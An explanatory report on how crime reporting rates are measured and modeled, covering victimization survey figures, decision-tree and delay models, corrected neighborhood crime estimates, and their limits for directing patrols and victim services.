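# Using Predictions of Crime Reporting to Guide Policing and Community Support: Benefits and Risks of Misuse

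## Crime that happens, crime that is reported and crime that police discover

Police never learn of many crimes. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that police in the United States learned of about 48% of violent crimes other than homicide and about 30% of property crimes in 2024. The share varies by offense, victim and place, so a map of recorded crime can differ considerably from a map of all crime. Researchers have built statistical models to address this problem. A reporting model predicts whether, or how soon, someone will tell the police about a crime. A corrected crime estimate adjusts police records for unreported crimes. Some researchers propose using such results to assign patrols, while others propose using them to direct victim services and outreach. Judging either proposal requires knowing how crimes come to be recorded in police databases and how often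 they are missed.

### From event to database

Suppose someone breaks into a flat and takes a laptop. Before reporting it, the tenant must notice the theft and think of it as a crime. This is easier when a door has been forced than when a bicycle may only be mislaid or a relative has shoved someone. *Crime Victims' Decisions to Call the Police* (Xie and Baumer, 2019), a review of research, describes a model with three steps: the victim labels the event a crime, judges how serious it is, and decides what to do about it. Victims often talk to friends and relatives during this process, and the advice they get affects what they do.

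If the tenant calls the police, the burglary becomes a reported incident, meaning a crime the police learn of from a member of the public. A witness, another member of the household, a teacher or a manager can also report a crime. If nobody calls, the burglary may still become a discovered incident, meaning one the police find themselves, for instance when a patrol passes as the burglar climbs out of the window. The number of discovered incidents depends on where officers go and what they look for. Discovery matters most for offenses such as drug possession, where no victim has a reason to call.

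An officer then has to write up the incident. The officer may conclude that no crime took place or file it under a different offense. Recorded crime is whatever the police enter, whether someone reported it or they discovered it themselves. American police agencies send their records to the FBI voluntarily, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, and the FBI uses them to compile national statistics.

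The reporting rate is the share of crimes that victims or witnesses report to the police. It links what happens to what the police hear about:

reported crimes = all crimes × reporting rate

Suppose two districts have equal populations. District A has 100 crimes in a year, of which 20% are reported, so the police receive 20 reports. District B has 60 crimes, of which 50% are reported, so they receive 30. Anyone who ranks the districts by reports will wrongly conclude that B has more crime. This mistake is an example of selection neglect, which means treating the crimes in the data as if they represented all crimes.

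Unequal reporting reverses the ranking of two districts only when their reporting rates differ by a larger factor than their crime levels. A has 1.67 times as much crime as B, but B's reporting rate is 2.5 times A's, so the records rank B higher. If B's rate were only 1.5 times A's, the records would understate the difference in crime but keep the districts in the right order. The size of the gap in reporting rates therefore matters, and police files cannot show it because they leave out the crimes that nobody reported.

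### Measuring what the police do not hear

Researchers usually measure reporting with a victimization survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of people which crimes they suffered and whether the police were told. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) describes the National Crime Victimization Survey, which the United States runs alongside its police statistics. In a typical year, the survey covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or older in about 150,000 households. Interviewers ask about crimes in the previous six months, whether the police found out about each one, and why the victim did or did not report it. The reporting rate is the share of all the crimes respondents describe that they say the police knew about. This is slightly broader than the definition of reporting above, since it also counts incidents at which police were already present. The survey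 excludes homicide because the victims cannot be interviewed.

The table gives Tapp and Coen's figures for 2023 and 2024. It also gives rates for 2020–2023 by where the victim lives, from *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025).

| Percent reported to police | 2023 | 2024 | Urban, 2020–23 | Suburban, 2020–23 | Rural, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
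| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0 | 23.6 | 13.5 | 29.1 | 52.4 |
| Robbery | 42.4 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 49.0 | 72.8 |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1 | 69.1 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Simple assault | 40.9 | 40.4 | 32.3 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| All violent crime | 44.7 | 47.9 | 38.4 | 42.5 | 51.0 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
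| Other theft | 24.8 | 25.4 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| All property crime | 29.9 | 30.5 | 25.1 | 32.6 | 36.1 |

The rates for theft are solid, with victims reporting about three quarters of vehicle thefts and about a quarter of other thefts year after year. The rates for rarer violent crimes are much less reliable. It is hard to believe that reporting of rape halved in a year while reporting of robbery rose from 42% to 73%. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half the sample a new questionnaire and based that year's figures on the other half. The share of serious violence reported to police rose from about half to 60%, and in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* the crime analyst Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely cause. Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that only about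 49% of the people selected in 2024 answered. The survey's confidence intervals do not account for possible differences between those who answered and those who declined. If people who avoid interviewers also avoid the police, the true reporting rates are lower than those in the table.

The newest reporting rates are still those for 2024. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give crime totals for 2025 but no reporting rates, with final results due in 2027. The 2025 results come entirely from the new questionnaire and are not comparable with the old series. In 2024, when both versions ran, the new one yielded 28.7 violent crimes per 1,000 people and the old one 23.3. The gap was generally wider for offenses that often go unreported, according to Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*. The survey supplies the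 denominator of the reporting rate, so if victims had reported none of the additional violent crimes to police, the 2024 rate would fall from 48% to about 39%. That assumption is extreme, but it illustrates how much the rate can depend on the questionnaire's wording.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In Canada's 2004 General Social Survey, according to Xie and Baumer, 34% of women and 17% of men who had suffered violence from a partner said the police were involved. In an American survey from the mid-1990s, the figure was 30% among women who had suffered assault, stalking or threats from anyone, including partners. The National Crime Victimization Survey's figures for partner violence are much higher, at 47% in 2023 and 61% in 2024. The two American surveys differ more from each other than the older one does from the Canadian survey, which suggests that definitions and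 methods account for much of any apparent difference between countries.

Differences between places are easier to interpret within one survey. City residents report 38% of the violent crimes they suffer and rural residents 51%, a ratio of 1.3. In 2024 city residents also suffered about twice as much violence per head (34.0 crimes per 1,000 people against 16.7), so cities still rank higher in reported violence, but by a factor of roughly one and a half instead of two. For rape and sexual assault, the rural reporting rate is almost four times the urban one. Both rates are based on few cases, but a ratio anywhere near that size could reverse the order of two places with quite different amounts of crime, as in the example of districts A and B.

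### Why people stay silent

Tapp and Coen list the most common reasons why victims do not report crimes. Victims may think that the crime was too trivial or a personal matter, or that the police would not or could not help. They may also fear reprisal or be reluctant to get the offender into trouble. Many researchers say that victims weigh the protection, compensation or return of property they could gain by reporting against the time, embarrassment and risk of retaliation it may involve.

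The seriousness of a crime has a stronger link with reporting than any other factor researchers have studied. Injury, financial loss and the threat of worse harm all make a call to police more likely, which fits the gap between aggravated and simple assault in the table. The victim's relationship to the offender has a less consistent effect. Studies of American data from the 1970s and early 1980s found that women reported rapes by strangers more often than rapes by men they knew. Many later studies found no such difference, which some scholars attribute to changes in law and attitudes. In 2024, 65% of domestic violence was reported, compared with 51% of violence by strangers, though the two rates were nearly equal in 2023.

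Victims at school or at work often tell a teacher or a manager instead of the police, which may partly explain why victims aged 12 to 17 have a reporting rate of only 22%, against 58% for those aged 65 or older. Xie and Baumer describe evidence that the way officers respond to one call affects whether a victim calls again. They also describe evidence that stops and other contacts initiated by police make later reporting less likely, especially among poor and Black people who felt the contact was unjust.

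### Race, poverty and neighborhood

Most studies find either no racial difference in reporting or higher reporting among Black victims, so groups with less trust in the police do not necessarily report less crime.

The seriousness of the crime explains part of the puzzle. *Severity Matters* (Lantz, Wenger and Malcom, 2022) analyzed 21,510 incidents from the American survey for 2003–2016, controlling for other features of the victim, offender and offense. For severe incidents, the predicted probability of a report was 0.62 with a Black victim and 0.54 with a White one. For less severe incidents, it was 0.43 and 0.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For hate crimes, however, Black victims were more likely than White victims to report even less severe incidents. The paper suggests that an urgent need for help overrides reluctance to deal with the police, but its data could not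 be used to test this.

Using the same survey for 1994–2016, Zaykowski and colleagues (2019) found in *Examining the Paradox of Crime Reporting* that poverty and the lack of a high school education made a report more likely when the victim was female and less likely when the victim was male. A study that combines male and female victims could therefore easily find that poverty makes no difference. Crimes against poor Black women were the most likely to be reported, and crimes against poor Black and Hispanic men were the least likely.

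Single-year figures don't reliably show how reporting varies with income. In 2023, victims in households earning under $25,000 reported 39% of violent crimes, compared with 54% for those in the next bracket up. In 2024, the lowest bracket had the higher rate, 56% compared with 43%.

The neighborhood itself also affects whether people report crime, at least at the extremes. In an earlier study that Xie and Baumer review, Baumer found that reporting of simple assault dropped sharply only in the most disadvantaged neighborhoods, and Dutch researchers found a similar pattern. Xie and Baumer themselves found lower reporting in areas with a high concentration of immigrants, but only in counties without a long history of immigration. An analyst who assumed that residents of every poor or largely Black neighborhood underreport crime would therefore be wrong about many of these neighborhoods, and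 probably most wrong about serious violence.

### Forecasting where crime will occur

Place-based predictive policing means forecasting where crime will occur to decide where to patrol. It builds on the older practice of sending officers to hot spots, which are small areas with a lot of recorded or predicted crime. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025) cites a 2018 finding that 90.8% of American police departments had adopted hot spot policing, a figure that covers simple mapping of past crime as well as forecasting. The most common technique, kernel density estimation, spreads the weight of each past incident over the surrounding area and adds up the results, and the places with the highest totals are the hot spots. Another family of models, self-exciting point processes, adds the assumption that each crime temporarily raises the chance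 of another one nearby. Both methods use police records of incidents. Commanders send patrols to the areas with the highest values, and because those patrols discover further crimes there, the forecasts can influence the data used for later forecasts, which is known as a feedback loop.

### Three things a model can predict

Discussions of this subject often confuse three quantities: how likely a crime is to be reported, how much crime will be reported, and how much crime there is. Districts A and B have different figures for each.

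A prediction of crime reporting gives the probability that a single crime will be reported. If only the district is known, that probability is 0.2 for a crime in A and 0.5 for a crime in B. A model needs examples of both reported and unreported crimes to learn these probabilities. The examples come from victimization surveys, since police files hold only the crimes that police know about. A high probability of reporting does not indicate how much crime a district has.

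A correct forecast of reported crime for the period would be 20 incidents in A and 30 in B. Predictive policing systems forecast a similar quantity, recorded crime, which also includes incidents that police discover. These forecasts are easy to check by counting the new records when the period ends. But a system whose forecasts were perfectly accurate could still send most of its patrols to B.

When people ask where crime is worst, most mean the number of crimes that happen, which is 100 in A and 60 in B. No database records this number. An analyst can estimate it by dividing reports by the reporting rate, but this requires a rate for each district, and national surveys interview too few people in any one neighborhood to provide one. Public versions of the survey data also usually omit neighborhood identifiers to protect confidentiality. If the assumed rate is wrong, the estimate will be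 wrong too. District A has 20 reports and a true reporting rate of 20%, which implies 100 crimes. An analyst who assumes a rate of 40% would estimate only 50, and A would once again appear to have less crime than B.

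## Models that predict whether and when a victim will report

A national victimization survey accumulates records of thousands of crimes, and most of the records show whether the police found out. Researchers can train a model to predict reporting on these records. Gutierrez and Leroy (2007), in *Predicting Crime Reporting with Decision Trees and the National Crime Victimization Survey*, did this with 28,069 personal crimes, such as robbery, assault and purse snatching, from the American survey for 1992–2004. They hoped to learn more about when victims report, and planned to build their models into a decision support system for law enforcement.

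### How a decision tree sorts incidents

A decision tree sorts incidents into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the victim is older than 23, and gives the same prediction for every incident in a final group. To choose the questions, an algorithm tries each variable and splits the incidents on the one that best separates reported crimes from unreported ones. It repeats this within each new group until further splits no longer help.

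The algorithm uses entropy to measure how mixed a group is. If p is the share of crimes in the group that victims reported, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when victims reported half the crimes and 0 when they reported all or none of them. Suppose 50 of 100 victims reported the crime against them, which gives an entropy of 1. Of the 40 victims aged 23 or under, 10 reported (entropy 0.81), and of the 60 older victims, 40 reported (entropy 0.92). The average weighted by group size is 0.88, so splitting by age reduces entropy by 0.12. If no other variable reduces it by more, age becomes the tree's first question. A tree with only that question would predict that older victims report and younger ones do not, and it would be right about 70 of the 100 crimes.

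The survey file had 828 variables. Gutierrez and Leroy removed 232 of them, including identification codes, interview details, and 77 variables that they thought depended directly on whether the victim had reported. They built four trees, choosing the variables differently for each. The first two each used the 30 variables most strongly associated with reporting, as measured by chi-squared for one tree and a related measure, Cramér's V, for the other. The third used forward selection, which starts with the best predictor and keeps adding whichever variable improves accuracy most, until accuracy starts to fall. The fourth used only variables that earlier research had linked to reporting.

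| How they chose the variables | First question in the tree | Final groups | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Medical care at home, a neighbor's or a friend's | 1,075 | 66.0% |
| Cramér's V | Medical care, residual answers | 1,003 | 65.9% |
| Forward selection | Total days lost | 678 | 68.8% |
| Earlier research | Type of crime | 126 | 64.5% |

The percentages come from cross-validation. The software divided the data into ten parts and predicted the outcomes in each part with a tree built from the other nine. The score for forward selection is probably a little too high, because forward selection used the same cross-validated accuracy to choose the tree's variables. Gutierrez and Leroy planned a test on data from 2005, which would have avoided this problem.

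The trees' accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of always guessing "not reported", which equals the share of crimes that go unreported. The paper uses 57.4% for that share and reports that the trees beat it by about 10 percentage points. But 57.4% is the share for all crimes in 2005, including burglaries and other property crimes, which the trees did not cover. Of the 27,615 cases in the paper's results, 14,427 (52.2%) were unreported. The trees beat the correct baseline by 12 to 17 points, more than the paper claims.

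### Predictors that give away the answer

Some of that advantage comes from outcome leakage, where the predictors include information that follows from the outcome or restates it. One of the 16 variables in the forward selection tree is labeled "Thought Crime But Didn't Call Police". It matches a question on the 2001 form of the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Victimization Survey* (2001), which asks about anything the respondent thought was a crime "but you did NOT report to the police". If an incident comes to light through this question, the answer already shows that the respondent didn't report it. Another variable, "Check B: Attack, Threat, Theft", matches an item that interviewers fill in only for people who have just said that they called the police about something, so any entry is a strong clue that the incident was reported. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had last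 updated the core questionnaire in 1992, so the 2001 wording should apply to most of the data.

These two variables probably affect few cases, since both questions cover only incidents that the respondent has not already mentioned. A more serious candidate is whether the victim got help from a victim service agency. This variable came first in both statistical rankings, and forward selection also picked it. Such agencies offer emotional support and guide victims through the criminal justice process. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2011) found that an average of 9% of victims of serious violence received their help between 1993 and 2009. In 41 states, police must tell victims that compensation exists, according to Police Chief Magazine's *What Does the Data Tell Us About Law Enforcement-Based Victim Services*. Many victims may therefore reach an agency because they went to the police. Some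 may go to an agency first and decide to report after talking to its staff. In both cases the help comes after the crime, so nobody can know about it in advance.

Several other predictors have the same timing problem, including total medical expenses and the days the victim lost, which is the first question in the most accurate tree. The place where the victim received medical care is less clear-cut. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Crime Incident Report* (2008), interviewers ask about it only if the victim was injured and received care, so the variable partly indicates injury, which is a valid predictor. But Gutierrez and Leroy point out that health professionals must report some violent crimes, so the treatment itself may have led to some of the reports.

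To forecast whether the victim of last night's robbery will call the police, an analyst using the forward selection tree would have to enter how many days the victim will lose, whether an agency will help, and whether the victim will later say that they did not call the police. The survey has these answers because its interviewers come months after the crime. A forecaster never has them, so the tree's 68.8% accuracy would not carry over to real forecasts. The variables can still interest a criminologist who wants to know what tends to accompany reporting.

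The tree based on earlier research is least affected by leakage. Its main variables are the type of crime, the victim's age and the victim's relationship to the offender, which are all fixed before anyone decides whether to call. The paper says this tree had five variables but lists only four. Its accuracy of 64.5%, about 12 percentage points better than guessing, is the fairest indication of how well these trees could forecast reporting.

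Even a tree without leakage would be awkward for police to use, because they would need to know the type of crime and the victim's age, and they know neither for an unreported crime. They can instead apply a reporting model to the crimes in their own files. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) uses survey data to estimate how likely the police are to hear about crimes with given characteristics, and attaches that probability to each matching police record. If crimes of some kind have a 25% chance of reaching the police, each record stands for about four crimes. The paper uses this to estimate how often all crimes, not just recorded ones, lead to an arrest. Neighborhood estimates of unreported crime apply similar reasoning to places.

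### Predicting how long victims wait

Police files also show how long people waited before reporting a crime. *Understanding spatial patterns in rape reporting delays* (Klemmer, Neill and Jarvis, 2021) used public crime records from New York and Los Angeles to predict these delays. An earlier paper, *Modeling Rape Reporting Delays Using Spatial, Temporal and Social Features* (2018), tried similar methods on New York data.

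The 2021 study covers 5,928 completed rapes in New York and 3,725 in Los Angeles, all committed in residential buildings and reported between 2013 and 2018. The median reporting delay was four days in New York and three in Los Angeles, and about 30% of the reports came a month or more after the crime. People usually reported assaults to the police on the day they happened.

Klemmer and colleagues predicted whether a report came within a day, a week or a month, and also the length of the delay on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few very long delays from dominating the results. Their predictors were the victim's age, sex and race, the date and location of the crime, and census data on the area, such as poverty, household size and languages spoken at home. They compared linear models with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, and with Gaussian processes,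 which can account for similarities between nearby cases. All performed about equally well. The table compares the most accurate model for each task with always guessing the more common outcome.

| Percent correct | New York, best model | New York, guess | Los Angeles, best model | Los Angeles, guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one day | 64.6 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Within one week | 67.2 | 56.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 |
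| Within one month | 69.0 | 64.6 | 74.2 | 70.2 |

The gains range from 2 to 11 percentage points. For the length of the delay, the best models explained 12% of the variation in New York and 20% in Los Angeles. The paper calls this substantial, but at least 80% of the variation remains unexplained. The victim's characteristics alone explained about 10% and 14%, and adding the date raised this to about 12% and 19%. Information about the neighborhood then added less than two percentage points in either city, so it does little to help predict how long a particular victim will wait. Median delays still differ between police districts by more than chance would explain, especially in Los Angeles, which is why Klemmer and colleagues think that support organizations could use their findings to decide where to offer services.

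Victims under 18 waited longer to report than adults, and male victims waited longer than female victims. Asian and Latino victims waited longer than Black and White victims. Delays were also longer for rapes that occurred in winter or on federal holidays. In some models, delays were longer for rapes in areas with more poverty or more people without insurance.

The holiday result may partly reflect how police record dates. When a victim cannot remember the exact day, police in both cities enter an approximate one, so "early March" becomes March 1. People who report after months or years are more likely to have forgotten the day, so crimes dated the first of the month tend to have longer delays. January 1 is also a federal holiday and falls in winter. Klemmer and colleagues describe the practice, but none of their predictors marks the first of the month. Some of the apparent effect of holidays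 and winter could therefore be leakage, because a long delay can change the recorded date.

The model contains no information about unreported rapes, because a delay exists only when someone reports. For example, two districts might each have 100 rapes. In the first, victims report 10, all within a day. In the second, they report 50, half of them after more than a month. A model of delays would single out the second district, although far more rapes go unreported in the first, which is another example of selection neglect. Klemmer and colleagues reply that delay is a close proxy for not reporting at all, citing research on adolescent girls and young women. This is plausible for age, since victims aged 12 to 17 also have a very low reporting rate in the national survey. Police data cannot show whether it also holds for neighborhoods.

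### Newer models and simulated victims

Many researchers still prefer logistic regression, which weights each predictor, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Examining the Paradox of Crime Reporting* used it to compare victims by sex, race and poverty. Varline (2024), in *Crime Incidents and Victim Demographics*, fitted two such models to the American survey for 1994–2020 and found that reporting was related to whether there was a weapon, the victim's sex and whether the offender was a stranger. Victims know all of this when they decide whether to call, so these predictors pose little risk of leakage.

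Cybercrime is harder to model, partly because people often do not recognize it. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) describes a survey of 204 adults in Canada. Only half said at first that they had been victims, but 91% recognized at least one incident when they saw specific examples. Respondents had reported 31% of 411 incidents. In a logistic regression with several predictors, only time had a statistically significant effect, though other effects could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Not knowing where to report made up 22% of the reasons for not reporting. A publicity campaign could quickly change that, and a model trained before the campaign would then underestimate reporting.

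Some researchers simulate human decisions with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They describe a person and a situation to the model, have it choose what that person would do, and repeat this for many invented people. Nobody appears to have checked a simulation of the decision to report against a victimization survey. *VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025) simulated crime victims for training exercises, but tested whether human raters found the conversations lifelike.

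*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulation with crime statistics, but it simulated offenders, not victims. It placed 10,000 invented people in situations such as a barroom quarrel and counted how many chose to commit a crime. With one language model, the results for three of four countries came close to official crime rates. For assault in the fourth, a developing country, that model gave a rate of 2.2% and another gave 41%, while the official rate was 0.03%. The paper attributes such gaps to underreporting in the official figures. Underreporting may well contribute, but it cannot explain why one model's rate is 19 times the other's. The simulated and official rates also aren't directly comparable, because the simulation measures the share of people who attack someone in a single tense scene rather than the number of assaults per resident.

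A proper test of simulated reporting would give a language model the details of real survey respondents, withhold whether they reported, and compare its predictions with the survey by offense and type of victim. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) similarly checks simulated people's attitudes toward computer security against established findings. For crime reporting, the test would need new data, because a language model may have learned the published reporting rates during training. The rates for 2025, due in 2027, would work for any model trained before their release. The test would also need to examine small groups separately. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) raises doubts about whether language models can stand in for marginalized people, and in the American survey poor Black and Hispanic men were among the victims least likely to report.

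### From a group to one person

If a classmate punches a 15-year-old girl in a rural area, she belongs to two groups of victims with different reporting rates. In the American survey, the rate was 22% for violent crimes against victims aged 12 to 17 and, according to Wang and Thompson, 46% for simple assaults on rural residents. Both figures are correct. A model with more variables would put her in a narrower group and give yet another figure.

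A probability of 0.22 means that about 22 of every 100 victims with the same values on the model's variables will report. The model can't identify which 22, because that depends on factors it doesn't include, such as whether a parent insists on calling the police or a teacher deals with the matter at school. An agency that expects 1,000 such victims can still plan for around 220 reports, provided the rate was accurate and has not changed.

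Turning the probability into a yes or no loses much of this information. A decision tree predicts "not reported" both for a group in which 49% of victims report and for one in which 5% do. The most accurate of Gutierrez and Leroy's trees misclassified about a third of the reported crimes, even with the help of leakage. A prediction of "not reported" is therefore no reason to doubt a victim who comes forward.

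## Estimating unreported crime in each neighborhood

Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate would give an estimate of total crime, but police records contain only the number of reports. Twenty reports could come from 100 crimes of which victims report 20%, or from 40 crimes of which they report 50%, and the records can't distinguish between the two. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different values of the unknown quantities lead to the same data.

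*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Suppose the number of crimes in a place follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of λ. Suppose also that victims report each crime independently with probability p. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λp. Analysts can therefore estimate λp from the reports, but they cannot separate λ from p, however many reports they collect. In Bradshaw and Blei's simulations, more data made the estimate of λp more precise, but the separate estimates of λ and p stayed uncertain and still depended on the analyst's initial assumptions.

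### How errors in the rate spread

Every method of estimating unreported crime needs information from outside police records, and errors in that information carry over into the estimate. If the true reporting rate is 20%, then 20 reports correspond to 100 crimes. Assuming a rate of 15% would give an estimate of 133 crimes, and assuming 25% would give 80. Errors of the same size change the estimate much less where most victims report. With a true rate of 70%, 20 reports correspond to about 29 crimes, and assuming 65% or 75% would give about 31 or 27. Corrected estimates are therefore least reliable for the places and offenses with the largest share of unreported crime.

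Chance adds further error even when the analyst knows the reporting rate exactly. If 100 crimes happen and each has a 20% chance of being reported, the number of reports typically differs from the expected 20 by about 4, which is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8). The analyst divides the number of reports by 0.2 to estimate total crimes, so the estimate is typically off by about 20.

Some errors in the assumed reporting rates do not change how neighborhoods rank. If every assumed rate is too high by the same factor, every estimate is too low by that factor, and the order stays the same. The order changes only when the errors differ between neighborhoods, so a method for deciding where to send patrols or services mainly has to get the differences between neighborhoods right.

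### Rates from a national survey

An analyst can estimate unreported crime using the reporting rates from a victimization survey. In 2024, American victims reported 40.7% of burglaries and trespasses. Dividing burglary reports by 0.407 multiplies every neighborhood's count by about 2.5, so the burglary hot spots stay the same. A map of all crime combined would change somewhat, because thefts, which victims seldom report, would count for more relative to robberies.

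The analyst can refine the rates by the victim's age, the injury or the presence of a weapon. This still assumes that two victims with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to report, regardless of where they live. But Baumer found that reporting of simple assault drops sharply in the most disadvantaged neighborhoods, where a correction would matter a great deal.

### Borrowing information from adjacent areas

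Other methods use geography to make up for the missing local rates. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) presents one for flood complaints in New York after Hurricane Ida. If nobody in a census tract complains but people in all the surrounding tracts do, that tract has probably flooded too. In the model, the chance that a tract is flooded rises with the number of flooded tracts next to it. The probability that a flooded tract produces a complaint depends on its population, income, racial makeup and other demographics. The model assumes that dry tracts never produce complaints.

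For example, suppose a tract has a 60% chance of having flooded, based on the surrounding tracts. If a flooded tract has only a 20% chance of producing a complaint, receiving no complaint lowers the chance of flooding only to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4), or 55%. If a flooded tract has a 90% chance of producing one, receiving no complaint lowers the chance of flooding to 13%.

Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to roughly the first four hours of complaints, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported flooding, and used it to predict which others would report later. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a tract that later reported above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.680, against 0.647 for using the share of adjacent tracts that had reported. But a version that gave every tract the same reporting rate scored 0.682.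 Later complaints therefore give little reason to prefer the version in which reporting rates vary with demographics, although the choice between the two would change where inspectors are sent. The demographic version was clearly better only at identifying true flooding in simulated data (0.642 against 0.520), which the researchers had generated from that same version.

The method would also face a difficulty with crime because adjacent neighborhoods may share a reluctance to call the police. Heavy rain falls on adjacent tracts alike, so a tract with no reports stands out among flooded ones. But if nobody in a whole part of the city reports crime, each neighborhood's lack of reports will make the others look safer.

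Jiang and Xie (2024), in *A Graph-Prediction-Based Approach for Debiasing Underreported Data*, assume instead that adjacent areas have similar reporting rates. They applied their method to about 580,000 emergency calls made in Atlanta in 2019, divided among the city's 78 police beats. Taking logarithms turns the product of crimes and reporting rate into a sum. If y is the number of reports in a beat, u the logarithm of its crimes and v the logarithm of its reporting rate, the algorithm looks for the values of u and v that minimize

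Σ (log y − u − v)² + λ₁ Σ (difference in v between adjacent beats)² + λ₂ Σ (u − predicted u)²

The first term keeps the estimates consistent with the reports. The λ₁ term penalizes sharp changes in the reporting rate from one beat to the next, and the λ₂ term penalizes crime levels that differ from what a beat's population, income and education would predict. (Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the analyst chooses.)

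These penalties help separate crime from reporting, but the overall level of crime is still hard to determine, as Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, which extends the method to overreporting. If the estimated crime in every beat is doubled and every reporting rate is halved, the expected reports stay the same, and so do the differences in v between beats. The constant term in an ordinary regression could absorb the doubling, so the λ₂ term would not change either. The method gets a unique answer by ruling out predictors that can reproduce a constant, but this solution is arbitrary. Without a constant, the estimated amount of crime can depend on whether the analyst enters the share of adults who finished high school or the share who did not, even though both contain the same information.

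In two of Jiang and Xie's simulated examples, the estimated number of incidents was off by about 3% and 13%, but they built the simulated data to satisfy their assumptions. They had no true count of incidents for Atlanta. Both papers note that the estimated reporting rates are highest in downtown, midtown and other prosperous areas, and describe this pattern as plausible. It may be, but plausibility is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, especially since emergency calls are not a count of crimes and several people may call about the same incident.

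### Priors as a tiebreaker

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Bradshaw and Blei used priors to estimate sexual assaults at 1,973 American colleges from 2014 to 2019. Of their 11,369 annual records, 42% showed no reported assaults. They derived two priors from the National Crime Victimization Survey. The prior for the reporting rate is centered on 22%, with half of the probability between 10% and 43%, and the prior for assaults is centered on 4.1 per 1,000 people a year. They describe these priors as a tiebreaker between explanations that fit the records equally well. The survey is an imperfect match because it measures reporting to the police, while the colleges count reports to campus authorities.

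The number of reported assaults grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. Over those years, the model's estimate of the reporting rate rose from 17% to 24%, while its estimate of the number of assaults stayed fairly stable, so most of the growth probably came from more reporting. Estimated reporting rates also differed widely among colleges. In 2019, Randolph College had 4 reports and an estimated reporting rate of 53%, while the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had 5 reports and an estimated rate of 14%. Dividing the reports by these rates gives about 8 assaults at Randolph and 36 at Columbia.

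Such differences depend on which equation the analyst puts each predictor in. In this model, being a junior college can affect the reporting rate but not the number of assaults. So if junior colleges have few reports for their size, the model will mostly attribute this to low reporting. It estimates that the odds of a report are about 86% lower there. But fewer assaults may happen at these colleges, for instance because fewer of their students live on campus.

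Bradshaw and Blei withheld about 20% of the records, and the model reproduced features of them, such as the share with no reports, reasonably well. However, this tests only the product λp. In a more informative sensitivity analysis, they assumed that true reporting rates were 10% to 75% lower than the survey indicates. The estimated number of assaults rose considerably, but an increase in reporting remained the more likely explanation for the growth in reports. The model overestimated assaults in simulations where victims' decisions to report were linked, as they might be when one person's report encourages another's.

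### What a real check would require

None of these papers compares its estimates with true counts outside a simulation. Researchers can make that comparison for some other urban problems. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million reports from New York residents with about a million government inspection ratings, which cover five types of incident. The ratings can show conditions in places where nobody complained. For rodents, the researchers removed every inspection that a complaint had triggered, since those would have reintroduced the reporting bias. Inspectors can't count past crimes such as robberies. The nearest equivalent would be a victimization survey large enough to give a reporting rate for each neighborhood, and it would still miss crimes that people hide from interviewers.

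Without such a survey, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, looked for areas with unusual crime records instead of estimating unreported crime. They divided Mexico City into 1,058 hexagonal areas and used 1.86 million crime records to describe each one by its mix of offenses, the timing of incidents, reporting delays and similar features. They used a neural network to find the 32 areas most similar to each, and flagged the 5% of areas that differed most from their matches. They present the flagged areas as places to investigate, because the records cannot show whether an unusual pattern comes from underreporting, land use, policing or something else.

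The method's list of places to investigate may be unreliable. The five highest-ranked areas had only 32 to 45 records each, close to the study's minimum of 30, while the average area had about 1,760. When 33 incidents are spread over the 24 hours of the day, the pattern will often look unusual by chance. The method can also miss underreporting that an area shares with the areas it is matched with, as Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge.

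### A neural network with a branch for reporting

Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, tried to build the correction into a crime forecast. Their neural network predicts which census tracts in Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis will be hot spots the next day. It has two branches:

- The crime branch uses past recorded crime, the day of the week and mobile phone data on people's movements to predict the true number of crimes.
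- The reporting branch uses census data to predict the reporting rate, as a number between 0 and 1. For property crime it uses poverty and unemployment. For violent crime it uses poverty and six other variables, including the shares of foreign-born residents and of people who cannot speak English.

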